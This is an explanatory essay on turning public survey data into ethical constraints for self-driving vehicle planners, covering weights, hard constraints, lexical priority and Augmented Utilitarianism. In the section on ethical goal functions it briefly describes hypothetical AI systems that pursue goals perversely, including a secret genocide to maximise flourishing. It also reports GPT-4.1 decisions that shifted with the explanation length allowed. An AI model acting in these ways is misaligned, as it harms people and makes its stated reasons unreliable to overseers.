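# Building ethical constraints into self-driving vehicles from public survey data

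## What a self-driving vehicle decides and what it means to forbid an action

An automated, or self-driving, vehicle has software that performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. Part of that software, the planner, compares possible paths and speeds and picks one. People have to choose the numbers used in the comparison, such as how much a minute of delay counts against passing a cyclist slightly closer. They also have to decide whether some manoeuvres are forbidden whatever their benefit. Engineers could make these choices themselves, but some researchers want the public to help, and have used surveys, workshops and choice experiments to find out what people think a vehicle must never do. Turning the answers into working prohibitions inside a planner is harder than it looks, and whether it can be done is an open question.

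An ordinary overtaking manoeuvre is a better place to start than an unavoidable crash, because most driving involves no such crash. Much of the public discussion has dealt with unavoidable crashes, as in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a vehicle should spare.

### A car behind a cyclist

A car follows a cyclist on a two-way road. Double white lines run down the middle, solid on the car's side, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied a similar scene in *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026). They took it from a video in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta software stayed behind a cyclist for a long stretch of road with double yellow lines, although the opposite lane was empty. In their version, the lane is 3 metres wide, the car is 1.8 metres wide, the cyclist rides at an assumed 13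 km/h and the speed limit is 50 km/h. A kilometre takes more than four and a half minutes at the cyclist's speed and 72 seconds at the limit. If the car passed without leaving its lane, 1.2 metres would remain for both the cyclist and the gap between them.

The software first uses cameras and other sensors to estimate where the lines run, how fast the cyclist is riding and how far away the oncoming car is, each with some error. It then predicts where everyone will be over the next few seconds. For the oncoming car, the useful quantity is time-to-collision, the time left before the two cars would meet if neither changed speed or course. Suryana and colleagues varied it between 1.7 and 8.5 seconds, and they cite field data in which human drivers overtake with about 3.3 seconds to spare on average. The cyclist is harder to predict because she may swerve round a pothole.

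The planner then generates candidate paths and scores them. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner of this kind in simulation. A search program builds routes from short, predefined movements. Each route gets a penalty with four components (length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles, and entry into areas that traffic rules prohibit), and each component has its own multiplier. The planner picks the route with the lowest penalty, and a controller turns it into steering and acceleration, correcting at every time step.

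End-to-end systems do not have these separate steps. A neural network maps sensor data directly to driving actions, without producing a list of intermediate options that engineers can inspect. Engineers can remove a forbidden path before the comparison only if the system has a planner that lists possible paths.

In this scene, one person can bear a risk for another's benefit even if nobody crashes. Giving the cyclist more room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Waiting behind her avoids that risk to the oncoming driver, but it delays the passenger and keeps a car at the cyclist's back, which cyclists find stressful. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, already listed crossing the centre line to pass a cyclist among the risks that a vehicle must weigh, and held that any activity that shifts risk from one person to another involves ethics. Iyad Rahwan, one of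 the researchers behind the Moral Machine, argues in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* that lane position and the aggressiveness of overtaking pose the same trade-off as the famous dilemmas.

Tiny differences in risk on a single pass add up across a fleet. Suppose passing a little closer adds one chance in ten million of killing the cyclist. No driver would notice the difference, but a fleet that made 100 million such passes a year would kill ten more people. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) gives the US government's count of 1,166 cyclist deaths in 2023 and notes that overtaking accounts for a disproportionate share of severe injuries and deaths among cyclists.

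There is some evidence that laypeople see lane position as a moral matter when asked about it. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move the car left or right. The middle position minimised the overall chance of a collision. When the two neighbouring cars held unequal numbers of people, participants on average moved the self-driving car from the middle towards the one with fewer. They had to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved, which is not true of ordinary traffic, so the distances they chose are not a guide to real ones.

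### Weights, constraints and priorities

A goal function is a formula that scores possible actions. An ethical goal function is an explicit goal function that people set based on society's values, rather than one the vehicle learns for itself, and it is the subject of a research programme. The function scores actions using attributes, which are the morally relevant features of an action or outcome. Each attribute has a weight, a number that determines how much it raises or lowers the score.

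The table applies one to the cyclist case. The penalty points are invented, and the lowest total wins.

| Candidate path | Delay | Closeness to cyclist | Danger from oncoming car | Crossing the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Pass now, across the line | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Wait for the oncoming car, then pass across the line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

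With these weights, the car waits for the oncoming car to go by and then passes. If the weight on crossing the line doubles from 4 points to 8, that path totals 10 points. In the same road situation, the car keeps following instead, because following totals only 8.

At either setting, the rule about the line is a soft constraint, meaning that breaking it adds a finite penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. If the passenger is late and the weight on delay also doubles, the total penalty is 14 for following and 11 for waiting and then passing, so the car now crosses the line.

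The planner that Suryana and colleagues simulated in 2025 normally gives the forbidden area beyond the line a weight so large that the search avoids it as if it were an obstacle. A supervising program keeps a satisfaction score between 0 and 1 for each of three parties: the policymaker who wants the lines respected, the cyclist, and the driver. When any score drops below 0.7, the planner searches again, and the weight on the forbidden area can fall. In the simulated run, the driver's score fell below the threshold at 11.5 seconds. The car then crossed the line, passed the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. A version without the supervisor stayed behind the cyclist throughout and took 35 seconds. The paper describes no oncoming car in this test, so the hardest part of the scene is missing. Most people who say "never" also probably don't mean a rule that the car can break after eleven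 seconds of waiting.

A hard constraint is a condition that an action must meet to be considered at all, whatever its other merits. If staying on the correct side of the line is a hard constraint, both line-crossing paths are excluded before the planner compares totals. With the original weights, the car keeps following the cyclist, which is presumably what the designer intended. With the late passenger's weights, however, following totals 14 and squeezing past inside the lane totals 12, so the planner picks the lower total and sends the car past the cyclist with almost no gap. Forbidding the car to cross the line has led it to do something worse that no constraint forbids. The designer could, and probably should, add a minimum passing distance as another constraint, but any hard constraint rules out only what it specifies, and the goal function still ranks the actions that remain.

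Lexical priority is an ordering in which a lower-ranked aim counts only between actions that tie on every higher-ranked one. If the law ranks first, physical risk second and delay third, following and squeezing past tie on the law, since neither crosses the line. Following carries much less risk, so the car follows, however late the passenger is. If physical risk ranks first instead, the car waits and then passes, because that carries 1 point of risk against 2 for following, and the choice is settled before the law is considered.

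Ranking a vehicle's aims in strict priority is awkward in traffic because two estimates of risk almost never tie exactly. The top aim therefore decides almost every choice, and the lower aims have no effect unless engineers agree to treat small differences as ties. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists in automated driving, one of whom remarked that a vehicle that put zero risk first might not move at all.

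Writing down a priority order is also different from enforcing it. For *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a model that takes in images and text, a priority list: avoiding physical harm always comes first, and legality, efficiency, comfort and other reasons are then weighed against one another. With an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away and one style of prompt, the model chose to overtake in 28 of 30 runs when it could explain itself at length. With the same priorities but instructions to explain itself in only a few sentences, it never chose to overtake. GPT-4.1 was no longer new when they tested it, so the results are weak evidence about later models, but they show that stating a priority can fall well short of constraining a model's choices.

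Philosophers have long argued over the two styles of reasoning in these examples. Consequentialist ethics judges an action by its results, so a consequentialist would have the car cross the line whenever doing so offered the best balance of expected benefits and harms. Deontological ethics holds that some duties and rights must be respected regardless of the results, so a deontologist might forbid the car to endanger the cyclist for the passenger's convenience, even if the expected benefits outweighed the harms.

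Goal functions correspond only loosely to consequentialism, and hard constraints only loosely to deontology. A consequentialist can favour a hard constraint because she does not trust the vehicle's estimates, and a goal function can penalise lawbreaking for its own sake. Goodall (2014) came close to equating the software with the theories in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*. His primitive goal function multiplied the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and added up the products, and he pointed out that such a sum could steer a car into a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. He saw problems with rules too, because a computer applies them literally. A ban on harming humans, for example, would rule out hard braking, which can cause whiplash.

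### What a "never" can forbid

People who say that a vehicle must never do something may have quite different objects in mind, and a programmer has to know which.

A constraint can forbid an act, such as crossing the line. A map and a camera can provide much of the information needed to detect that act, but the British rule against it has exceptions. Rule 129 of the Highway Code, in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, says that drivers MUST NOT cross a solid white line nearest to them, and then lists the exceptions. One lets a driver cross if necessary, provided the road is clear, to overtake a bicycle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. Rule 165, in *Using the road*, bans overtaking across such lines and refers back to the exceptions. In the cyclist case, the prohibition therefore applies while the oncoming car approaches, stops applying once the car has passed, and applies again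 if the cyclist speeds up from 13 to 17 km/h. A planner that enforces the rule needs a good estimate of the cyclist's speed and some definition of "clear".

Suryana and colleagues interviewed specialists about the version with double yellow lines and an empty opposite lane. Most treated the law as conditional and put safety first. Several said that the vehicle should overtake despite the markings, and only one, an expert on the legal side of automated vehicles, said outright that it should stay behind. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the interviewers asked what would happen next, and only some specialists volunteered an opinion about what *should* happen.

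A prohibition can instead apply to an outcome or a level of risk. "Never hit a cyclist" prohibits an outcome, but no planner can guarantee compliance because the cyclist also moves. Taken literally, the rule would forbid driving at all. A planner can enforce a limit on estimated risk by discarding any path on which the chance of striking the cyclist exceeds, say, one in a million. Goodall mentioned a precedent in radiation protection, which combines the pursuit of overall benefit with a cap on any one person's dose. Someone still has to choose the limit, and because it applies to the vehicle's own estimate, a planner that underestimates the danger can hit people while staying within the limit on every trip.

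The third thing a rule can forbid is the use of a piece of information. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) reports that commentators who reach any conclusion from crash dilemmas generally propose that vehicles should not distinguish people by age, sex or similar characteristics. Such a rule restricts what information may enter the score, but forbids no manoeuvre and sets no limit on risk. Concern about these distinctions has a technical basis because, as Goodall observed, a vehicle with facial recognition could estimate the age and gender of the people around it and adjust its objective accordingly.

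A roadside observer could see a car cross a line but not whether the rider's age had influenced its path. To check, a tester would have to give the software two scenes that differ only in the rider's age and compare its choices. A ban on using age must also specify which parts of the software it covers. A child on a bicycle may be more likely to wobble, and it would be perverse to stop the prediction software from allowing for that. Most people who want vehicles to ignore age probably mean that the score should not count one person's injury for more than another's. A questionnaire item only about whether vehicles should "consider age" does not distinguish between these two uses of age.

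### What a survey would have to supply

Writing for general readers in *Ethical challenges self-driving cars will face every day*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the hard questions of everyday traffic concern everyone in a city or society, which must therefore agree on answers. The case for asking the public rests on this point. Krügel and Uhl go further and suggest that a driving algorithm trained on data that reflect the judgements of a representative sample could help build consensus.

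People agree more easily on a general rule than on the exact constraint needed to implement it. If nearly every survey respondent accepted that a car must never endanger a cyclist to save its passenger time, that would seem to rule out squeezing past her within the lane. It would leave open how small a gap counts as endangering her, whether the car may cross the centre line instead, and how much danger to an oncoming driver would be acceptable. The rule also does not specify what the planner should do when no available action satisfies all the hard constraints, which engineers call infeasibility. This could happen if the cyclist fell while an oncoming car was level with her and a lorry was too close behind for the self-driving car to brake safely.

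## The theory of ethical goal functions

The proposal that society should write a vehicle's goal function grew out of research on far more powerful machines. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) wanted to stop artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI system as versatile as a person, from reaching its goals in ways nobody intended. They mentioned vehicles only as one possible application. Leon Kester, who works at the Dutch research organisation TNO, later co-wrote the papers that applied the idea to self-driving vehicles.

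Researchers worry about a failure they call perverse instantiation. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people ask a system to make them happy and it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. A better definition of the goal would help, since psychologists' measures of well-being also count things like relationships and achievement. But Aliman and Kester pointed out that a system with the goal of making everyone flourish could still carry out a secret genocide until only a few uninformed people were left, all of them flourishing. A formula that scores only final states would rate this outcome highly because it ignores how the system got there, which is what people object to.

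### Scoring more than the outcome

Classical utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, uses a function U(s′), where s′ is the state that results from an action. In a second paper, *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), Aliman and Kester replaced it with Uₓ(s, a, s′), where s is the starting state, a is the action and x is the person making the judgement. They call this approach Augmented Utilitarianism.

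The change matters even for the car behind the cyclist. Suppose the cyclist ends up with a bruised elbow and the passenger arrives on time. This could happen because the cyclist swerved into a car that had left her plenty of room, or because the car squeezed past her inside the lane. U(s′) must give both cases the same score because their final states match, but Uₓ(s, a, s′) can count the second as worse because it also depends on the earlier state and the car's action.

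The components of an ethical goal function come from dyadic morality, a theory by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. In this theory, people condemn an act more strongly the more clearly they perceive an intentional agent harming a vulnerable "patient", the one acted on. Aliman and Kester noticed that each traditional school of ethics concentrates on one part of this interaction. Virtue ethics is concerned with the agent's character, deontology with the action, and consequentialism with the outcome. They reasoned that if ordinary moral judgement draws on all three, a function based on only one is more likely to rank actions in an order that most people find wrong.

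The agent is the hardest part to apply to a car, because a planner has no character or intentions in the ordinary sense. Later vehicle research partly addresses this by considering blame. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) includes "moral responsibility" as an attribute, defined as how far an individual caused the risky situation. In the cyclist case, this attribute describes the person who swerved, not the car.

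Uₓ also depends on the state of mind of the person judging, including their bodily feelings, surroundings and memories. The same person may score the same scene differently in a few years, so Aliman and Kester want society to renew the function at regular intervals, as it does elections. They also suggest letting people experience future scenes as films or in virtual reality, and adding up how pleasant or unpleasant each moment feels. This looks like a poor guide in traffic, because a film of a cyclist getting hurt is unpleasant to watch whether or not the car made the best choice available.

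### What the sum does to a "never"

Nobody could score every possible scene, so Aliman and Kester propose an approximation. Society agrees on a list of measurable parameters and groups the correlated ones into clusters. Each person then divides one vote among the clusters, and the total is:

U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢₙ fᵢₙ(Cᵢ)

Cᵢ is a cluster of parameters and wᵢₙ is the weight person n puts on it. Each person's weights add up to 1. The preference function fᵢₙ sets how that person's score changes as the cluster's value changes, for example linearly or at an increasing rate. People can disagree on the weights, but they must agree on the list of parameters, the method of adding up, and a measure of success, such as how satisfied society is with the vehicles over time.

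In an invented example, ten people with linear preferences vote on two clusters, illegality and delay. Scores are penalties, so the option with the lowest total wins. Crossing the line scores 1 for illegality and 0 for delay. Staying behind the cyclist scores 0 for illegality and 0.5 for delay. Three people think a car must never cross the line, so they put their whole vote on illegality. The other seven put 0.2 of their vote on illegality and 0.8 on delay. Weighted by these votes, crossing totals 4.4 and staying behind totals 2.8, so the car stays behind. If the delay score for staying behind doubles to 1, its total rises to 5.6 and the car crosses.

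The three objectors meant that no delay could justify crossing. The formula records this as a weight of 1 each, which the other seven can outvote and which leaves the objectors no weight for any other concern. If a preference function could fall without limit, any one of them would have a veto, which is hardly better. Aliman and Kester do let designers impose legal rules and norms as constraints from outside the sum, and absolute prohibitions presumably belong there. But then some procedure other than the vote has to determine what those prohibitions are.

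### Whether the framework is non-normative

Aliman and Kester call Augmented Utilitarianism non-normative because it does not prescribe what people ought to do. According to them, the framework identifies what a society should want an agent to do *if* that society wants to maximise expected utility, and society itself defines the utility.

The label fits the weights, which the framework leaves open, but it fits the rest badly. Adding everyone's scores and picking the action with the highest total is a utilitarian way to decide, whatever the scores contain. Someone who believes that no number of small benefits can justify endangering one person disagrees with the addition itself, so no choice of weights will satisfy them. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) similarly argues that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, commits its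 users to a form of utilitarianism, and that designers should make this assumption explicit.

Dyadic morality is a theory of how people judge, and it does not establish that they judge rightly. Aliman and Kester treat the intuitions of most people in a society as the standard that a goal function should match, but if those intuitions are prejudiced, a function that matches them perfectly will be prejudiced too. Justifying the use of such a function in a car requires the further, normative premise that the public's judgement ought to govern the car.

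Later work adds detail about the framework but classifies it inconsistently. In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024), Gros and colleagues say the framework gives priority to minimising harm, and in the next sentence call it non-normative. Yet they derive their attributes partly from four principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice), all of which concern how people ought to act. In 2025, Gros and colleagues introduce Augmented Utilitarianism as one of several "normative frameworks" and later in the same paper call it non-normative. Chloe Gros's doctoral thesis, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026), calls it "meta-ethical", a word that usually refers to the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. "Procedural" would be more accurate, because the framework proposes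 a way for society to reach decisions. Its supporters have to defend that procedure on moral grounds, like any other.

### Traffic rules that rely on judgement

Traffic law gave the theory a practical problem to solve. In 2020, an expert group presented the European Commission with twenty recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. Three of its members also co-wrote *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021), a five-author response that quotes or summarises the two recommendations most relevant here. Recommendation 1 is that manufacturers should ensure that the vehicles reduce, or at least do not increase, physical harm to their users and other road users, compared with a benchmark calculated from conventional driving. Recommendation 4 is to consider carefully when a vehicle may depart from traffic rules.

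The recommendation on harm concerns totals, so it does not determine whether a particular car should mount a particular kerb. Reed and colleagues try to provide that guidance. They first argue that traffic rules presuppose discretion. British law requires "due care" and "reasonable consideration", and leaves drivers to work out what these demand. A car that obeys every specific rule may still be driving carelessly, for example if it drives exactly at the speed limit in terrible weather. Police and prosecutors also use discretion, and overlook many small breaches. An automated vehicle, however, records its own speed continuously, so every breach leaves a trace.

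Reed and colleagues tested the claim on two rules. They drew on a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which had received 178 responses from manufacturers, police forces, charities, law firms, private individuals and others.

Respondents disagreed about speeding, even though a numerical limit makes it look like the simpler case. Some allowed no exceptions. They feared that any tolerance would become the real limit, and argued that a car should never begin a manoeuvre it can finish only by speeding. Others would let a car speed briefly to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrived, or to slow down smoothly where the limit drops. Some suggested a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. Nobody wanted cars to go far over the limit, and respondents would not accept speeding just because a passenger asked.

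The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes an exception to the rule against driving on the pavement for a driver who proves to a court that he did it to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. A planner must determine whether the exception applies before it acts, but there is very little case law on what qualifies. A minority of respondents said that an automated vehicle should never mount the pavement. Most would accept it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would accept it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through. Only about a third would accept it to keep traffic moving.

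These answers show that informed people disagree about when a car should break a rule, but not how common each view is among the public, because organisations and individuals chose whether to respond. Reed and colleagues also informally consulted experts in their own network.

The answers also support the conclusion less firmly than Reed and colleagues suggest. Many respondents who allowed a breach set strict limits on it, such as a few seconds, walking pace or a pavement clear of people. These are hard constraints with written exceptions, much like the Highway Code's exception for passing a slow bicycle. Reed and colleagues reply that traffic varies too much for anyone to write all the exceptions in advance. They are surely right, but a vehicle could follow a short list of exceptions and otherwise obey the rule. It would sometimes be less safe than a vehicle with perfect judgement, but testing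 would be needed to show whether it would be less safe than one with an imperfect goal function.

### Learning judgement from examples

Reed and colleagues think a car will fail to learn discretion by training on millions of examples, even though human drivers learn it through experience. They argue that collisions are too rare for any set of training data to contain every situation that matters. Even with enough data, the car would not derive the values behind the behaviour, so it would have no principles to apply to a new situation. It also could not explain or justify its actions to a court.

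End-to-end deep learning was nevertheless becoming the predominant approach to planning, according to *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Gros and colleagues (2024) illustrate the weaknesses of this approach with GAIA-1, a model that the British company Wayve trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. GAIA-1 is an odd example because it predicts how a scene will unfold and generates video of it, but doesn't choose what the car does. A model like this could even ease the shortage of rare examples by producing unusual scenes for a driving system to train on.

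Reed and colleagues expected the use of automated vehicles on public roads to remain "an unrealistic objective" without explicit ethical goal functions or a complete overhaul of traffic rules. That forecast has not held up. By 2024, no legislature had enacted such a function, yet Gros and colleagues were citing complaints about robotaxis on city streets. Some of the complaints do support the worry about discretion, since they concerned vehicles that drove into wet concrete at roadworks or failed to make room for emergency vehicles.

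The claim that values cannot be learned from examples combines a prediction about a system's behaviour with a demand for control over it. The end-to-end systems of 2025 and 2026 are a harder test of this claim. If one of them reliably mounted the kerb at walking pace for ambulances, in streets unlike any in its training data, and stayed off it for impatient drivers, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. It would not meet the demand, because a minister who wanted the car to be more cautious near schools would find no line in the network to change. The company could retrain the system on different examples and test the result, but this gives a legislature much less direct control than editing a weight in an ethical goal function.

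Newer models can also describe their reasons in words, but this may not answer the complaint about explanation. In the *CARE-Drive* experiments, whether GPT-4.1 chose to overtake depended on how long an explanation the researchers allowed. This evidence is indirect because the model was not driving a car, but an explanation is of little use to a court if asking for a shorter one would have changed the decision.

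The research programme itself involves learning values from examples, in one sense. Gros and colleagues (2025) fitted their weights statistically to the choices that participants, mostly students, made between pairs of outcomes. But people had chosen the attributes beforehand and could read the weights afterwards. The defensible premise is therefore that a public authority cannot inspect or set values that a network has learned from driving data, which is enough for the rest of the argument.

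### Who would write the function

If the goal function has to be explicit, someone must write it. Reed and colleagues reject leaving this to manufacturers, because vehicles might then behave differently by brand and depart from society's values. They also reject the "ethical knob" that Contissa and colleagues proposed in 2017, which would let each passenger choose an altruistic, impartial or egoistic setting. A passenger who chose the egoistic setting might cause the death of a pedestrian who would have survived under another setting.

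Proponents of ethical goal functions want legislators to set the function after public consultation and tests in simulation. An international body, such as the United Nations working party on road traffic safety, would define a common format. Each country's transport ministry would set the values, and a car might load a new function when it crossed a border. Manufacturers could still compete on comfort or sportiness within the function's limits. Critics dispute whether consultation would give the result democratic authority. Reed has pursued the public consultation part of the proposal in a British project, *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, 2024), looking for ethical red lines, which are principles about automated vehicles on which the public broadly agrees.

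Later versions of the theory treat the law as less binding. In 2019, Aliman and Kester placed legal rules outside the sum, as constraints on every action. Reed and colleagues want the function to decide when a car may break a traffic rule, so those rules cannot be hard constraints. They also doubt that the function could apply only in emergencies, because someone would have to define the emergencies in advance. By 2024, Gros and colleagues were treating legality as a soft constraint, one attribute alongside physical damage, psychological damage, moral responsibility and damage to the vehicle.

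### The hybrid design

Reed, Gros and their colleagues propose a hybrid that keeps the car's neural networks as its learned part and adds symbolic software, which works with explicit statements and formulas that people can read. Gros and colleagues (2024) give the learned part the jobs that depend on recognising patterns: identifying objects, combining data from different sensors, locating the vehicle and predicting how others will move. The symbolic part plans the path, contains the ethical goal function and supervises the learned part.

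In the cyclist scene, neural networks would detect the bicycle and the oncoming car, and the symbolic part would combine these detections with explicit knowledge, such as the meaning of double white lines, before comparing paths. Engineers would be responsible for how well the vehicle perceives and plans, and regulators for its goals. If the car passed too close, investigators could in principle determine whether it had misjudged the gap or the goal function had given too little weight to the cyclist's safety.

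Gros and colleagues acknowledge the well-known drawbacks of symbolic software: experts have to write down the knowledge by hand, they make errors, and the number of combinations to check can grow beyond what a computer can handle. They cite a 2023 planner by van der Ploeg and colleagues that combined a structured database of traffic knowledge with path planning and ran in four simulated use cases with 309 variations. This is evidence that the architecture can work, but the planner assessed risk and did not use weights from the public.

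Perception and values are also less separate than they seem. Gros and colleagues object to purely learned driving partly because a network trained mostly on images of white people may be worse at recognising people with darker skin. But the hybrid still uses a network to recognise people. If that network misses someone, the goal function doesn't score the danger to them, however fair its weights are. Other attributes are even harder to perceive. To penalise psychological damage, the car has to use camera images and a speed reading to estimate how frightened the cyclist will be.

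### Four loops for revising the function

Society's views change, and the first version of any goal function will contain mistakes. To address this, the programme proposes the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop, a cycle of setting goals, building the system, watching what it does and revising it. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), a position paper by three TNO researchers, gives the most detailed account. Peter Werkhoven also co-wrote the vehicle papers with Gros. The position paper divides the process into four nested loops that run at different speeds, each setting limits for the ones inside it. The right-hand column of the table applies these loops to the cyclist case as an illustration.

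| Loop | What people do in it | In the cyclist case |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legislators, lawyers and ethicists set laws and principles | Decide whether a car may ever cross the line to pass |
| Design | Designers and developers choose how people will control the system | Make the line a hard constraint or give it a weight |
| Development (also called configuration) | Engineers implement the design, and users can set constraints or restrict use | Set the weights and the minimum passing distance, then test them in simulation |
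| Operation | Users run the system and report problems | Record close passes and send the findings back |

A team with a mandate to decide assesses the risks of unintended harm from one system in one setting, states the values at stake, chooses a mathematical model of harm if the system needs one, and checks the result before use and periodically afterwards. Elands and colleagues admit that no official body yet exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should, and that the method still needs a lot of research. Their examples of team members include legislators, ethicists, engineers, military users and campaigning organisations, but not ordinary citizens.

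Gros and colleagues (2024) add public participation to the process for vehicles. Participants rank an initial set of attributes in high-risk and low-risk scenes and suggest any that are missing. Regulators then check the results against the law, and the cycle repeats. Gros and colleagues believe that a large enough representative sample could produce an exhaustive list of attributes. This seems optimistic, because even a larger sample would miss a consideration that nobody thinks of until a crash happens.

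Revision could also make the function worse. According to dyadic morality, people's judgements of a harm can polarise step by step as they discuss it. If legislators reopened the function straight after a widely reported death, they would collect opinions when this effect was strongest. But if they revised it slowly, a mistaken weight would stay in every car until the next round. Hard constraints make the timing even harder. People who say that a car must never do something probably want the prohibition to be permanent, but a permanent prohibition would also make any mistake in it permanent.

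## The mathematics of a hard constraint

A planner solves the same kind of problem many times a minute. Among the things the car could do over the next few seconds, it looks for the one with the lowest cost that breaks no constraint. Engineers write this as:

minimise J(u) subject to gᵢ(u) ≤ 0 for every i

Here u is a sequence of steering, throttle and brake commands, and J(u) is the cost the planner predicts for it. Each gᵢ is a constraint, and a positive value means a breach. If the car must stay at least 1.5 metres from a cyclist, g is 1.5 minus the predicted distance. Commands that would leave 1.2 metres give g = 0.3, so the planner must reject them however low their cost. Engineers call a sequence feasible if it satisfies every constraint.

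The cost usually starts out with no ethics in it. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with a car that has to follow a path smoothly:

J = C₁ Σₖ eₖ² + C₂ Σₖ (δₖ₊₁ − δₖ)²

At time step k, eₖ is the car's distance from the desired path and δₖ is the steering angle. If the designer raises C₂, the car steers more gently and strays further from the path.

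### Ethics as costs and constraints

Gerdes and Thornton noticed that the two parts of this problem have counterparts in moral philosophy. Minimising J resembles consequentialism, provided that J captures the harms and benefits that matter. A constraint resembles a deontological rule, because no reduction in J can justify violating it.

Gerdes and Thornton advise against replacing constraints with very large penalties, such as making the penalty for a collision a million times that for a jerk of the steering wheel. When some penalties are orders of magnitude larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and produce abrupt commands. They compare the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great.

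One paper proposes constraints for collisions and costs for most traffic law. Its constraints follow the pattern of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics: the car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist, should not hit another vehicle unless that is the only way to obey the first rule, and should not hit anything else unless one of the first two rules requires it. The rules cover collisions instead of injuries because a car can classify an object as a pedestrian more easily than it can predict how badly someone will be hurt. Traffic laws go into the cost because human drivers already weigh them against other things, as when they cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked van. In the paper's simulation of a blocked lane, a car with hard constraints at both lane boundaries stopped and stayed there, while a car with soft constraints could go round the blockage.

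The mapping is useful to engineers, but it fits deontology less well than it first appears. The constraint "do not collide" applies to a predicted outcome. A stationary car breaches it when someone else drives into it, as does a car that runs into a cyclist, though most deontologists would see a large moral difference between the two. Gerdes and Thornton want the car to have a duty not to *initiate* a collision. To express that duty, g would have to depend on who caused what, as well as where everyone ends up.

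A worse problem arises when the car cannot satisfy all its constraints. Gerdes and Thornton then replace the constraints with very high penalties for breaking them, and they acknowledge that this brings consequentialist reasoning back in. A planner that minimises the total violation of its constraints will steer into one pedestrian to save two others, but someone who thinks it wrong to steer into a pedestrian does not usually think that saving two others makes it right.

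### Putting a price on a breach

The standard way to soften a constraint is to add a slack variable, ε, which measures how far the car goes over the limit. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) uses it to keep a racing car on its track. With a simple linear penalty, the problem becomes:

minimise J(u) + ρε subject to g(u) ≤ ε and ε ≥ 0

The weight ρ is the penalty for each unit of breach. Suppose, as an invented example, that each metre the car moves inside the 1.5-metre limit takes 10 points off its penalty for being near oncoming traffic. If ρ is 9, the car moves in. If ρ is 11, any breach adds more points than it removes, so the car keeps the full distance, just as it would if ρ were 11,000.

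*Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) calls a penalty like this "exact". If the weight is large enough, the planner behaves just as it would under a hard constraint whenever it can satisfy every constraint. *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) applies the same condition to a car. With an exact penalty, the planner will not breach even a soft constraint to benefit the passenger, however large the benefit, as long as the car has a compliant option.

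The shape of the penalty matters, though. If the designer uses ρε² instead of ρε, the penalty for a tiny breach is almost zero, and the car in the example settles at ε = 5/ρ. It passes 5 centimetres too close when ρ is 100 and 5 millimetres too close when ρ is 1,000. Raising ρ shrinks the breach but never eliminates it, so the car always passes slightly inside the 1.5-metre limit.

It is also hard to choose a large enough weight, because it has to exceed the most that a breach could ever save, and nobody can calculate that for every street. The 2013 theorem covers convex problems, which roughly means problems with a single valley, but a car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right faces two. Choosing an enormous weight just to be sure it is large enough creates other problems, according to *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*.

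### Ranking the rules

Lexical priority avoids prices altogether. The planner gives each path a list of costs, c₁ to c_N, with the most important first, and compares two lists the way a dictionary compares words:

path x beats path y if, for some k, cₖ(x) < cₖ(y) and cⱼ(x) = cⱼ(y) for every j < k

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) address near-ties, where a path with costs (3.005, 100) beats one with costs (3.006, 2). They sort each cost into a few levels, so that exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h can count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as far worse.

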